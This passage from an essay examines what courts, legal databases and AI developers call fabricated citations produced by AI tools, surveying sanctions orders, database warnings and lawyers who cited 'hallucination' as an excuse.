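"AI misinformation" avoids this problem, but it is a slightly odd name for a wrong birthday given to one user, since people mostly use "misinformation" for false claims that spread.

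No one seems to have tested this argument. Researchers could have two groups read the same article about a chatbot, one version saying it "hallucinates" and the other that it "makes things up", and then ask both how they would feel about working with someone who hears voices. Still, a writer doesn't need much evidence of harm to avoid a word when the alternative has no drawbacks, and "invented citation" is no longer than "hallucinated citation". This is a reason to use plain words, but not much of a reason to switch to another medical term such as "confabulation".

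### What courts and developers write

Judges have had to choose words for invented citations whether or not theorists agree on a term. In an April 2026 order fining a lawyer $2,500, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein used "fabricated" for citations to cases that nobody can find by name, or that aren't where the lawyer said they were and have nothing to do with her point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the passage. Gorenstein's definition excludes wrong page numbers and wrong case names. It also excludes real cases on the right topic whose holdings she got completely wrong, although he calls those grossly misleading. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a court can apply it without knowing what produced the text. That helped here because the lawyer never explained where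 the citations came from.

Other judges mix their terms. In July 2026, Judge Hala Jarbou found that government lawyers had cited a nonexistent case in an immigration dispute. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026), she quoted an earlier decision that puts "hallucinate" in quotation marks and then refers to "fake, hallucinated cases", but wrote "non-existent case law" in her own closing sentence. In a patent suit, Judge Julie Robinson listed nonexistent quotations, nonexistent and incorrect citations, and misrepresentations of authority. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025), indicates that AI was involved but doesn't specify what the lawyers need to fix, as her list does.

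Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases in the United States, have become more cautious. At first, UNC Law Library reports, both copied the text of *Varghese* from Castel's order and added links from its citations. They later replaced the text with an image. Westlaw now warns of "unverified citations" and Lexis of "unverifiable" ones. Both words are weaker than "nonexistent", which suits a publisher that hasn't investigated each case. Lexis also plans to say what is wrong with a suspect citation, for example that it attaches a fictional quotation to a real case. Westlaw's change of wording has already stopped a librarian's automatic search for such cases from working.

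The developers' vocabulary has changed less, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI used "hallucination" with some unease in its GPT-4 report, and the figures The Next Web reported for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 are still hallucination rates. A company that wants to show progress has a reason to keep the same label across models, though this helps only if it also keeps the same test.

Charlotin's database covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five a day. Vaquill AI reports that 1,492 of these were in the United States. Counts vary by source: in early June, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

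Ott (2026) writes in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer knows the hallucination story by now. If so, knowing the word hasn't been enough to stop the filings. But the rising total doesn't show that lawyers check less than they used to, because more people now use chatbots for legal work and about 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves.

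### "Hallucination" as an excuse

Some lawyers have tried to use the word "hallucination" in their defence. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer told the court that his false citations came from "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct". He then filed more false citations, as Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* recounts. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found bad faith and entered judgment against his client.

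Plain words can serve the same purpose. In Alabama, the lawyer Joshua Watkins called his misuse of AI an inadvertent technical error. Judge Anna Manasco found that he had intentionally misled the court, and the case ended in $47K of sanctions (The Volokh Conspiracy, *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions*, 2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that contained a nonexistent decision, made-up passages of legislation and statements from people who don't exist, after a law clerk used an AI tool. The court called the errors "clerical", but the appeal judges were not persuaded and sent the case to a different judge.

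These excuses all failed, though the news is less likely to cover cases where a judge quietly accepted one. "Technical error" and "clerical" attribute no mental state to the software, but people still used them to make fabricated material sound like a minor mistake. Pantsar and Fabry's plain vocabulary helps keep readers from imagining that the software has a mind, but it is less effective at stopping people from hiding what went wrong.
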